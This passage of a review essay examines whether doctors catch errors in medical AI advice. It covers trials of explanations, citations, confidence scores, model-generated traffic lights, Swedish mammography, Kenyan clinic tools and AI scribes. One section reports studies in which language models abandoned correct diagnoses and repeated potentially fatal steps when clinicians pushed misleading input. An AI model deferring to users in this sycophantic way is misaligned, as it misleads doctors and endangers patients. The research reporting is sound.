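In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

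In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasons, and in 25.0% to 30.6% with the diagnosis alone, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. The paper concludes that the reasons helped radiologists find the model's mistakes, but these figures do not show that they helped more than the diagnosis alone. The reasons made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. Asking for reasons also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%. In cases where the model was equally accurate in every format, the reasons had no significant effect.

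The ranked list did the most harm. Radiologists chose its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list for three of the seven patients with a wrong top diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses outside it, but that would not explain why radiologists passed over right answers that were on the list.

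### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation should be a better safeguard than a fluent explanation because it gives the doctor a source to check. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease and shows the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 doctors first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer to each question, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

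In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. When no citation seemed to support CORA, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%).

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 568 | 168 |
| CORA was wrong | 46 (8%) | 46 (27%) |
| Doctor ended right although CORA was wrong | 8 of 46 (17%) | 23 of 46 (50%) |
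| Doctor ended wrong although CORA was right | 32 of 522 (6%) | 35 of 122 (29%) |

The doctors' ratings were informative, since CORA's answers were wrong more than three times as often when no citation seemed to support them. But half of the wrong answers did seem to be supported, and doctors caught few of those.

The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because doctors rejected many correct answers too. In 50 cases, the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, but no citation seemed to support CORA's answer. Doctors refused the right answer in 33 of them. Across all 168 decisions without apparent support, doctors ended up right 65% of the time, while copying CORA would have made them right 73% of the time. They were too suspicious of these answers, and they also trusted answers with apparent support too readily.

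The experiment does not prove that the citations misled anyone. A plausible wrong answer may be more likely to come with a citation that seems to fit, and may also persuade doctors without it. Doctors who were already wavering may also have rated the passages generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would settle the matter, in which right and wrong answers are shown with a passage that supports the answer, one that only shares its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. They also cite research in which citations made non-experts trust an LLM's answers more, even when the citations were chosen at random.

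A cited passage can be about the right disease and still not justify the answer. Suppose an LLM recommends doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a guideline that recommends it for rosacea. The passage is genuine, but it does not mention pregnancy, and doctors generally avoid the drug in pregnant patients. To catch the error, the doctor has to ask whether the passage justifies prescribing the drug to this patient, not just whether the quotation is accurate.

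### Confidence scores and hidden outputs

A confidence score can help a doctor decide which outputs to examine closely only if the score is lower when the system is wrong. This was true of the model in the lung pathology trial, so showing pathologists its confidence scores might have prevented many false rejections, but the trial did not test this.

Other systems give some of their errors low uncertainty scores. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. Some of the classifications were wrong but had low uncertainty. The paper concludes that the scores alone were not enough to prevent overconfidence in the model. That is plausible, but five people are too few to show how often the problem would occur.

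A developer can go further and hide the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and written cases of acute respiratory failure. The model scored each of the three causes from Jabbour's earlier experiment separately, and the clinicians chose treatments. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few right ones.

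On decisions where the model's scores were mostly wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the scores. Hiding the scores restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians were then more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated than they were without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating this condition may be more harmful than overtreating it.

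The clinicians had all confirmed that a hidden score did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Perhaps some still took it as a hint that the disease was absent, or concentrated on the diseases that still had a score. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which gave the method an advantage it would not have in a hospital. A real system would have to guess which scores were wrong, and would leave some of them on the screen.

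### A traffic light made by other models

General warnings have not worked well. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when given flawed advice. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which "cognitive forcing", a set of techniques for making people stop and reconsider, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. A warning about a particular output could work better.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in 2026 with 72 doctors who had been trained in AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning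 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Three LLMs produced the rating. According to the trial's registered plan, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was the same model that gave the advice. Each would produce a confidence score for the recommendation. The light would be red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three scores were 100%, and orange otherwise.

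The figure for ChatGPT's average accuracy was the same in all six cases, so it could make doctors more or less cautious, but only the rating and the light could help them decide which recommendation to doubt. The trial tested everything together, so it does not show which part helped. Its main result is an average score for diagnoses, supporting evidence and next steps, which cannot be used to calculate the catch rate or the false rejection rate.

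In the safeguard argument, the doctor notices an error by using something the system lacks. In this trial, other machines did much of the error detection. The doctor still had to decide what to do about a red light and find a better diagnosis, but the result is better evidence for a machine check combined with a doctor than for the doctor's own interpretation. Patients have no reason to mind if the combination works, but a hospital that bought the advice without the lights would be wrong to expect the same benefit from its doctors.

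Two further groups would help to separate the contributions. The first group could see lights with randomly assigned colours. If it did as well as the group with real lights, the real lights helped only by making doctors more careful. The second group could use software that withholds every recommendation with a red light. If it did as well as the group with real lights, letting doctors decide how to respond to the light added nothing.

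The lights may also work less well on errors that LLMs make on their own than on planted ones. The researchers wrote the planted errors, so GPT-5.1 was judging advice it might never have given. LLMs are more likely to share an error with one another than with a doctor, and when the adviser and its judges share one, the light may well be green.

### Who answers first

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output can compare the two. If she sees the output first, she may anchor on it, meaning that her judgement stays too close to it. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one order or the other. When the AI came first and gave written reasons, the share of doctors who deferred to it was 19 percentage points higher. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the orders.

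The trial by Everett and colleagues gives some support to showing clinicians the AI's analysis first. Overall scores were similar whether GPT-4 or the clinician went first, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first may protect a doctor from a wrong output but also make her slower to accept a right one. If so, the better order depends on how often the system is wrong.

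Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. The doctors who used CORA had all answered alone first, yet they gave up some right answers. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients for laryngeal disease before reviewing the answer of an AI system that analyses sound. In 102 assessments, the clinician was initially right and the model was wrong, and the clinician switched to the model's answer in 24 of these. When clinician and model initially disagreed, clinicians adopted the model's answer 39% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. This small difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

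The order also affects the AI's answers. In Everett's trial, clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system together with the case. GPT-4 listed the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second, even though it was instructed to work independently. Complete overlap in recommended next steps also rose, from 24% to 52% of the sampled cases.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in 21 versions of eight LLMs. The study ran each of 61 difficult published cases 20 times. The model received the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with a misleading list that left out the right diagnosis. It was always supposed to do its own analysis.

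With the expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Part of this gain came from copying, since the list contained the right diagnosis. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, ranging from a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no meaningful change for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

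Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician dispute the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o changed its answer every time the clinician argued for the right diagnosis against its wrong one, and 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis against its right one. A doctor who persuades such a model therefore learns almost nothing about whether she is right. The versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning accepted about 27% of the arguments for a right diagnosis and 6% to 7% of those for a wrong one, so their agreement was stronger evidence that the clinician was right, but they also rejected most corrections.

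A doctor's authority may make a model more likely to accept the doctor's mistake. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models a wrong diagnosis in identical words, attributed either to a clinician or to a lay person. All seven were less accurate when it was attributed to a clinician. On one set of exam questions, the gap was 4.5 to 14.5 points for general models and 20.2 to 37.7 points for models specialised in medicine.

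Lopez and colleagues found that it helps when clinicians admit doubt. When they added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, the three models they tested recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading list, and still benefited from the expert's list. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs worked better against those suggestions. Across all 21 versions, this method cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones.

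A hospital can keep the doctor's and the model's opinions independent until they are compared. Its software can ask the model for an answer before the doctor enters hers, and hide that answer until she has finished. This is safer than telling the model to ignore what the doctor wrote, which did not work in either study. The doctor can still accept a wrong answer from the model after seeing it.

### A second doctor and enough time

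When a doctor and a model disagree, Amoei and colleagues want the hospital to ask another clinician who has seen neither opinion. They have not tested this, but the pathology trial shows what it might achieve. After seeing the model's prediction, pathologists disagreed with it in only 7% of readings. The model was right in most of these, so a good second reader could have corrected many cases where the pathologist wrongly rejected its prediction. But about three-quarters of the model's errors would not have reached the second reader, because the first pathologist had agreed with them.

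To find the errors that doctor and model share, a hospital would have to give the second reader some of the cases on which they agree, which costs far more. The second reading also helps only if the second reader does not make the same error, and the cases that the model got wrong were hard for most of the pathologists too.

Time pressure makes doctors rely more on the AI. Two experiments in pathology, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's. For example, a pathologist who first says 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance. In both experiments, people moved further under time pressure.

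*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that time pressure seemed to make automation bias, the tendency to defer to an AI even when it is wrong, more severe. But time pressure also reduced pathologists' accuracy without AI, and the drop was less evident when they had AI help. A rushed doctor may therefore do better with a good system than without one, but be less able to catch its errors. The time pressure was simulated, and the experiments did not reproduce the interruptions and tiredness of a busy ward.

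### Better discrimination or only more trust

The next table shows how often doctors followed right and wrong advice in the two studies that allow a comparison. The figures for radiologists cover all cases, while those for skin doctors cover only cases in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, so the figures can be compared only within each study.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
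|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Radiologists: step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |
| Radiologists: ranked list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Skin doctors: no citation seemed to support the answer | 34% | 8% |
| Skin doctors: a citation seemed to support it | 77% | 65% |

Step-by-step reasons come closest to helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the effect is small and may come from the model giving better answers. The ranked list made them worse at this. Trust was higher when a citation appeared to support an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong, and the same was true of written reasons among lay people. Time pressure also increases reliance on the AI. A figure for a system's average accuracy can only raise or lower trust in all its outputs.

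An aid can help a doctor tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it looks different to her in the two cases. A written explanation may not, because LLMs can write equally fluent reasons for both. The traffic light is the most promising of these aids because it responds to the particular recommendation, but its trial did not report how often doctors rejected right and wrong advice. Recording the doctor's and the model's answers separately makes any disagreement visible, but does not show which answer is right. To settle that, the doctor still needs evidence about the patient, such as a repeated blood test or a passage that covers the patient's actual situation.

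## Evidence from clinics and screening programmes

In a clinic the doctor can get that evidence because the patient is in the room. She also has other patients waiting, most of the outputs she sees are right, and nobody tells her which are wrong. Studies of real care should therefore be the best test of the safeguard argument, but most measure whether patients do better when a hospital uses AI. As in the experiments, better results with AI would not show that doctors catch its errors.

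### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

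Earlier results had shown that AI-supported mammography screening found more cancers and reduced radiologists' work, but not whether it also missed more cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) answered that question in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

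| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women (calculated from the rows above) | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The difference in interval cancers is about 11 women and could easily be due to chance. But the trial only had to show that the AI method was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that the method also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The gain in sensitivity needs more caution, because screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent before the next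 screening. Earlier diagnosis will have helped some of these women, but other cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

So care improved, or at least took less work without becoming worse. The trial provides much less evidence about doctors overruling the system. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.1, so roughly one woman in ten had a score of 10 and a second reader. The radiologists recalled no more than about 2% of all women for further tests, so they cleared at least four-fifths of those with a score of 10. They clearly did not treat a high score as a diagnosis. However, a score of 10 only puts a woman in the group at highest risk, so clearing her does not contradict the system.

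The more dangerous error is a low score for a woman who has cancer, because only one radiologist then reads her mammogram instead of two. The catch rate for this error would be the share of such cancers that the single radiologist found anyway, which the main results don't include. Interval cancers include those that the AI and the radiologists together missed, plus some tumours that grew after the screening. MASAI therefore measured part of the final error in the earlier formula, but didn't separate the system's errors from the doctors' corrections.

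### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial of an LLM, comes closer to measuring both. The researchers worked with Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o. It read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green light for no problems, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, with advice. Officers could ignore it.

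The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. Both results are compatible with no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

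Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's notes more highly. The odds of a high rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a better note does not prove better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied two Nigerian clinics. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans that health workers had revised with an LLM, but doctors who examined the same patients on the day saw little or no improvement.

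A panel of six family doctors checked the tool's safety by reviewing 1,000 of the Kenyan trial's red alerts and the officers' responses to them. The following breakdown comes from the totals in the trial's flow chart.

| Panel's verdict on the AI's advice | Outputs | Officer rejected it | Partly followed it | Fully followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 206 (22%) | 532 | 180 |
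| Neutral | 40 | 9 | 25 | 6 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 17 (40%) | 16 | 9 |

In real care, officers caught 40% of unsafe outputs if only outright rejection counts, and up to 79% if every officer who partly followed unsafe advice left out the unsafe part. They rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But for each unsafe output they rejected, they also rejected 12 safe ones. The panel considered only 18 of the 232 rejections justified. If the panel was right, the officers' rejections did more good than harm only if following unsafe advice is over 12 times as bad as ignoring sound advice.

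The panel judged from the records, which may have omitted some of an officer's reasons. The patient might have been unable to pay for a test, for example, or might have already tried the drug. Premise 2 of the safeguard argument credits the person in the room with this kind of knowledge. Still, such reasons would have to explain about 200 rejections. The review also covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green light to a dangerous plan.

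### Harmful advice that the clinician had already chosen

An earlier study of the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked at a 2024 version that gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115. Officers did not act on it in 48 cases (42%), partly adopted it in 42 and fully adopted it in 25. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

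Agweyu and colleagues stress that, worryingly, officers followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. However, the two percentages were measured differently. Harmful advice counted as followed if any of it appeared in the final notes, whereas beneficial advice counted only if it reduced a risk that reviewers had found in the original notes. When the researchers re-examined the advice with major safety concerns, they found that most of the problems were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. In such a case the officer appears to have adopted harmful advice but has only kept to her own plan, so the error is one she shares with the tool and not a sign that she deferred to it.

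"Not acted on" also does not always mean that someone noticed a problem. Officers made no changes in 62% of the visits. An officer who clicked the button but never read the answer would get a perfect catch rate, because they would never act on a wrong answer.

Some of the tool's mistakes were easy for a local clinician to recognise. It read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although such readings are common at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In interviews for a separate study, clinicians said they trusted the tool less because it had recommended unavailable drugs. That reaction was reasonable, but it may also have led them to ignore good advice about other things.

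### What survives when doctors review AI-written text

An error in a draft note or letter stays there unless the doctor removes it. Yesil describes a trial of children's discharge papers in an October 2026 medRxiv preprint. Doctors edited most of the LLM's drafts, but 20 of the 44 unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations (45%) still reached the final papers. Families understood these papers no better or worse than those made from a template. A hospital that monitored only the share of drafts edited would have missed the remaining errors.

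The number of errors found in AI-drafted notes depends heavily on how errors are judged. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from the same 142 consultations. Two AI models from different companies tried to refute each suspected error. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. With the same model and evidence, changing only the reviewing instructions raised the share of suspected errors confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In one consultation, two of the products recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back. The audit did not measure how many errors remained after a clinician's review.

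The evidence from older speech-recognition software is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, cites research in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in the software's notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often makes obvious errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a paper by Dutch cardiologists, reports that it turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for "plant care" and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. An LLM that summarises a conversation is more likely to leave something out. *For the record* points out that omissions are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to think of what is missing.

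In a pilot at Stanford, eleven hospital doctors received nightly AI drafts summarising their patients' stays, and used them in 57% of 384 discharges. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the doctors gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm, and the study concluded that doctors could identify the omissions during review. But the error counts came from the same doctors who reviewed the drafts, so they leave out any omissions those doctors overlooked and cannot show what proportion of errors doctors catch.

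Doctors' edits can also make an AI draft less complete. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a South Korean study by Song, Park and colleagues, had six emergency doctors write notes by hand or edit AI drafts for 50 past cases. The edited notes were better than the handwritten ones. However, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reviewers gave the edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The difference is small, and a shorter note can be more useful, but the lower score suggests that the doctors removed some correct information.

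Other edits restore a doctor's judgement. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians editing an AI scribe's drafts added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A draft that says "pneumonia" where the doctor said "this could be pneumonia" may mislead the next reader, and the doctor can correct it because she knows how sure she was. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians use the drafts only for the sections of a note that they consider reliable.

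Catch rates are missing for most other systems in everyday use. MASAI does not provide one, and the tests of the Epic sepsis model compared its scores with diagnoses but did not record which wrong scores doctors disregarded. The Kenyan figures come from clinical officers using one model, and the discharge figures come from 44 errors at one hospital. To measure a catch rate, a hospital has to keep the unedited output and the final record, and have independent reviewers judge a sample of both that includes cases in which nobody noticed a problem. A log of edited words or dismissed alerts is much easier to keep, but it does not record who was right.

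### Rare errors and falling vigilance

In most experiments on wrong advice, a third to a half of the outputs were wrong. In the Kenyan trial, about 4% of the reviewed red alerts were wrong, and in screening a missed cancer is rarer still. At 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would clear one of these women about every six or seven working days, and might not learn of her cancer for two years.

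People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among images of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in breast screening. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal workload over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same mammograms in a session where half the women had cancer.

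These studies examined rare targets rather than rare AI errors, so we cannot tell from them how far the share of AI errors that doctors catch would fall. They do suggest that the catch rates measured in experiments are too high for a hospital with a good AI system. Telling doctors to pay more attention may achieve little, because the effect is partly a sensible adjustment. People who expect few targets want stronger evidence before reporting one, so they also raise fewer false alarms. Airports address the problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. A hospital could plant known errors in the same way, provided software removed any that the doctor missed before they affected a patient.

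### Alerts, drafts and the easiest response

When most alerts are false, doctors learn to dismiss them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified. But Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. The number of reminders is weak evidence of whether a particular one is right, so this drop looks more like habit or overload than judgement.

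The same doctor may override alerts by habit and accept drafts by habit, because closing an alert and signing a draft already in the record are the quickest responses. Officers in Kenya could ignore the tool without effort, and they left much of its good advice unused. Wrong abbreviations went through in the children's emergency department, where leaving the text alone took no effort. These cases involve different staff and tasks, so this explanation is only a conjecture. If it is right, a hospital can choose which mistake its doctors are more likely to make by deciding which response takes less effort.

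Time pressure makes the easiest response more attractive. Doctors in the Korean study took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average. Checking a summary against a patient's record requires much of the reading needed to write it, so a hospital can't expect both large time savings and thorough checks.

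A reviewer can satisfy premise 3 of the safeguard argument by spotting an error and still fail to stop it. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, a Substack essay by rationals, recounts a case from London in 2025. An AI tool summarised a letter about a man with tonsillitis and made up diagnoses of diabetes and probable angina and a list of medicines. According to the NHS, a member of staff noticed problems in the draft and corrected it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The man, who was healthy and in his twenties, was then invited to diabetic eye screening. A nurse about to take his blood questioned the entry, and together they found the mistake.

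### Loss of unaided skill

A doctor who always works with AI may also become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2025, from four Polish centres that had started using AI to find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

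If AI caused the fall, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. That would matter for the safeguard argument even where AI is always available, because doctors and AI would make more of the same errors. But the study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups of doctors. Including those done with AI, the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 74% more than before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which hints that something other than lost skill had changed as well. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then have all of them work without it.

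Clinicians can also learn from AI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult in the same Kenyan network before the trial. According to Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, clinicians who used it triggered fewer red alerts over time. They may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. If the difference from Poland is real, the feedback could explain it. AI Consult responded to a plan the clinician had already made, whereas the colonoscopy system pointed to polyps while the doctor was still looking.

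### A faulty system that a hospital switched off

The clearest case of staff stopping a faulty system involves the first version of the Epic sepsis model. In spring 2020, COVID-19 brought hospitals many patients who had fever and fast breathing but no bacterial sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues later examined 24 American hospitals and found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the pandemic. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, staff complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020.

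Several things made this possible. The errors were alerts, so everyone on the ward saw them, and there were so many at once that staff could notice the problem without counting. The explanation was also obvious to staff, who knew that their patients had COVID-19 and that the model had learned from patients who did not. Finally, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in 2021, the hospital had a committee in charge of clinical AI with the authority to withdraw the model. A nurse's complaint could therefore lead to the model's withdrawal.

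None of this would have helped if the pandemic had made the scores too low instead. The wards would have become quieter, and patients with sepsis would have gone without an alert one at a time, on different shifts. The care programme algorithm had this type of bias, which researchers found by comparing thousands of patients. To find such a fault early, the committee would have to regularly review patients who developed sepsis without an alert, even if no one on the wards had complained.

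## Legal duties, liability and the freedom to disagree

The committee at Michigan could switch off a faulty model for the whole hospital. A single doctor can only disregard its outputs one patient at a time, and premise 5 of the safeguard argument assumes that she has the time and freedom to do so. Laws and professional policies usually give her this freedom formally. They also affect what she must record when she disagrees, how much she can find out about the tool, and who pays if she is wrong.

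### The doctor as the person ultimately responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the authorities that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds the doctor "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm that results. She must be able to give a reason for following a recommendation, even if the patient does well. If she departs from it, she should record why and be ready to defend her decision if the patient does badly.

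Under the policy, a doctor's reason for disagreeing with a tool should generally be that the recommended care would fall below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the profession expects. This is too narrow for a case like the small blood clot in the lung, where guidelines did not settle the choice and the patient's fear of bleeding mattered. The policy also tells doctors not to ignore any result that a tool produces and to document how they used it, which no doctor could do for every score from the Epic sepsis model.

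When an algorithm is too complex to explain, the FSMB still expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output. She can usually think of a plausible explanation but has no way to check whether it is true. She can more realistically meet the other half of the requirement by explaining why following or ignoring the output was good care for this patient.

State boards have power over doctors but not over software companies, which helps explain why the policy places so much responsibility on doctors. The FSMB does recommend that hospitals train doctors, show them reports on each tool's performance and review the tools regularly. The World Medical Association also wants the physician to keep ultimate clinical responsibility, even when other professionals in a team help review the output. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization spreads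 responsibility more widely. It wants people to stay in control of medical decisions, but it also suggests holding everyone who develops or deploys a tool collectively responsible.

### When the doctor's review replaces the regulator's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

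The last condition puts a version of the safeguard argument into law. If the doctor can check the recommendations and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not review it as a device, so the doctor's check replaces the regulator's. To make the check possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the tool's purpose, its inputs, the data it is based on and its test results, and point out any missing information about the patient. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

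The FDA does not apply this reasoning to urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for an independent review and automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from a few routine measurements, but the rules apply if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours. The FSMB's policy has no exception for urgent decisions, so it expects a doctor to justify following an urgent alert even though, by the FDA's reasoning, she is unlikely to have time to review it properly.

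Doctors also depend on developers to disclose what data they used. A 2023 federal rule required suppliers of health record software to provide a "model card" describing each AI tool's training data and maintenance. Healthcare Dive reports that the federal health technology office proposed dropping this requirement, partly because no public evidence showed it had improved care. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026) opposes the change and calls the rule one of the most significant federal protections. The office is right to ask for evidence, since a busy doctor may never open a model card. But hospital committees can also use the cards, and without them it would be harder to notice when a label such as cost stands in for medical need.

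### Oversight and automation bias in Europe

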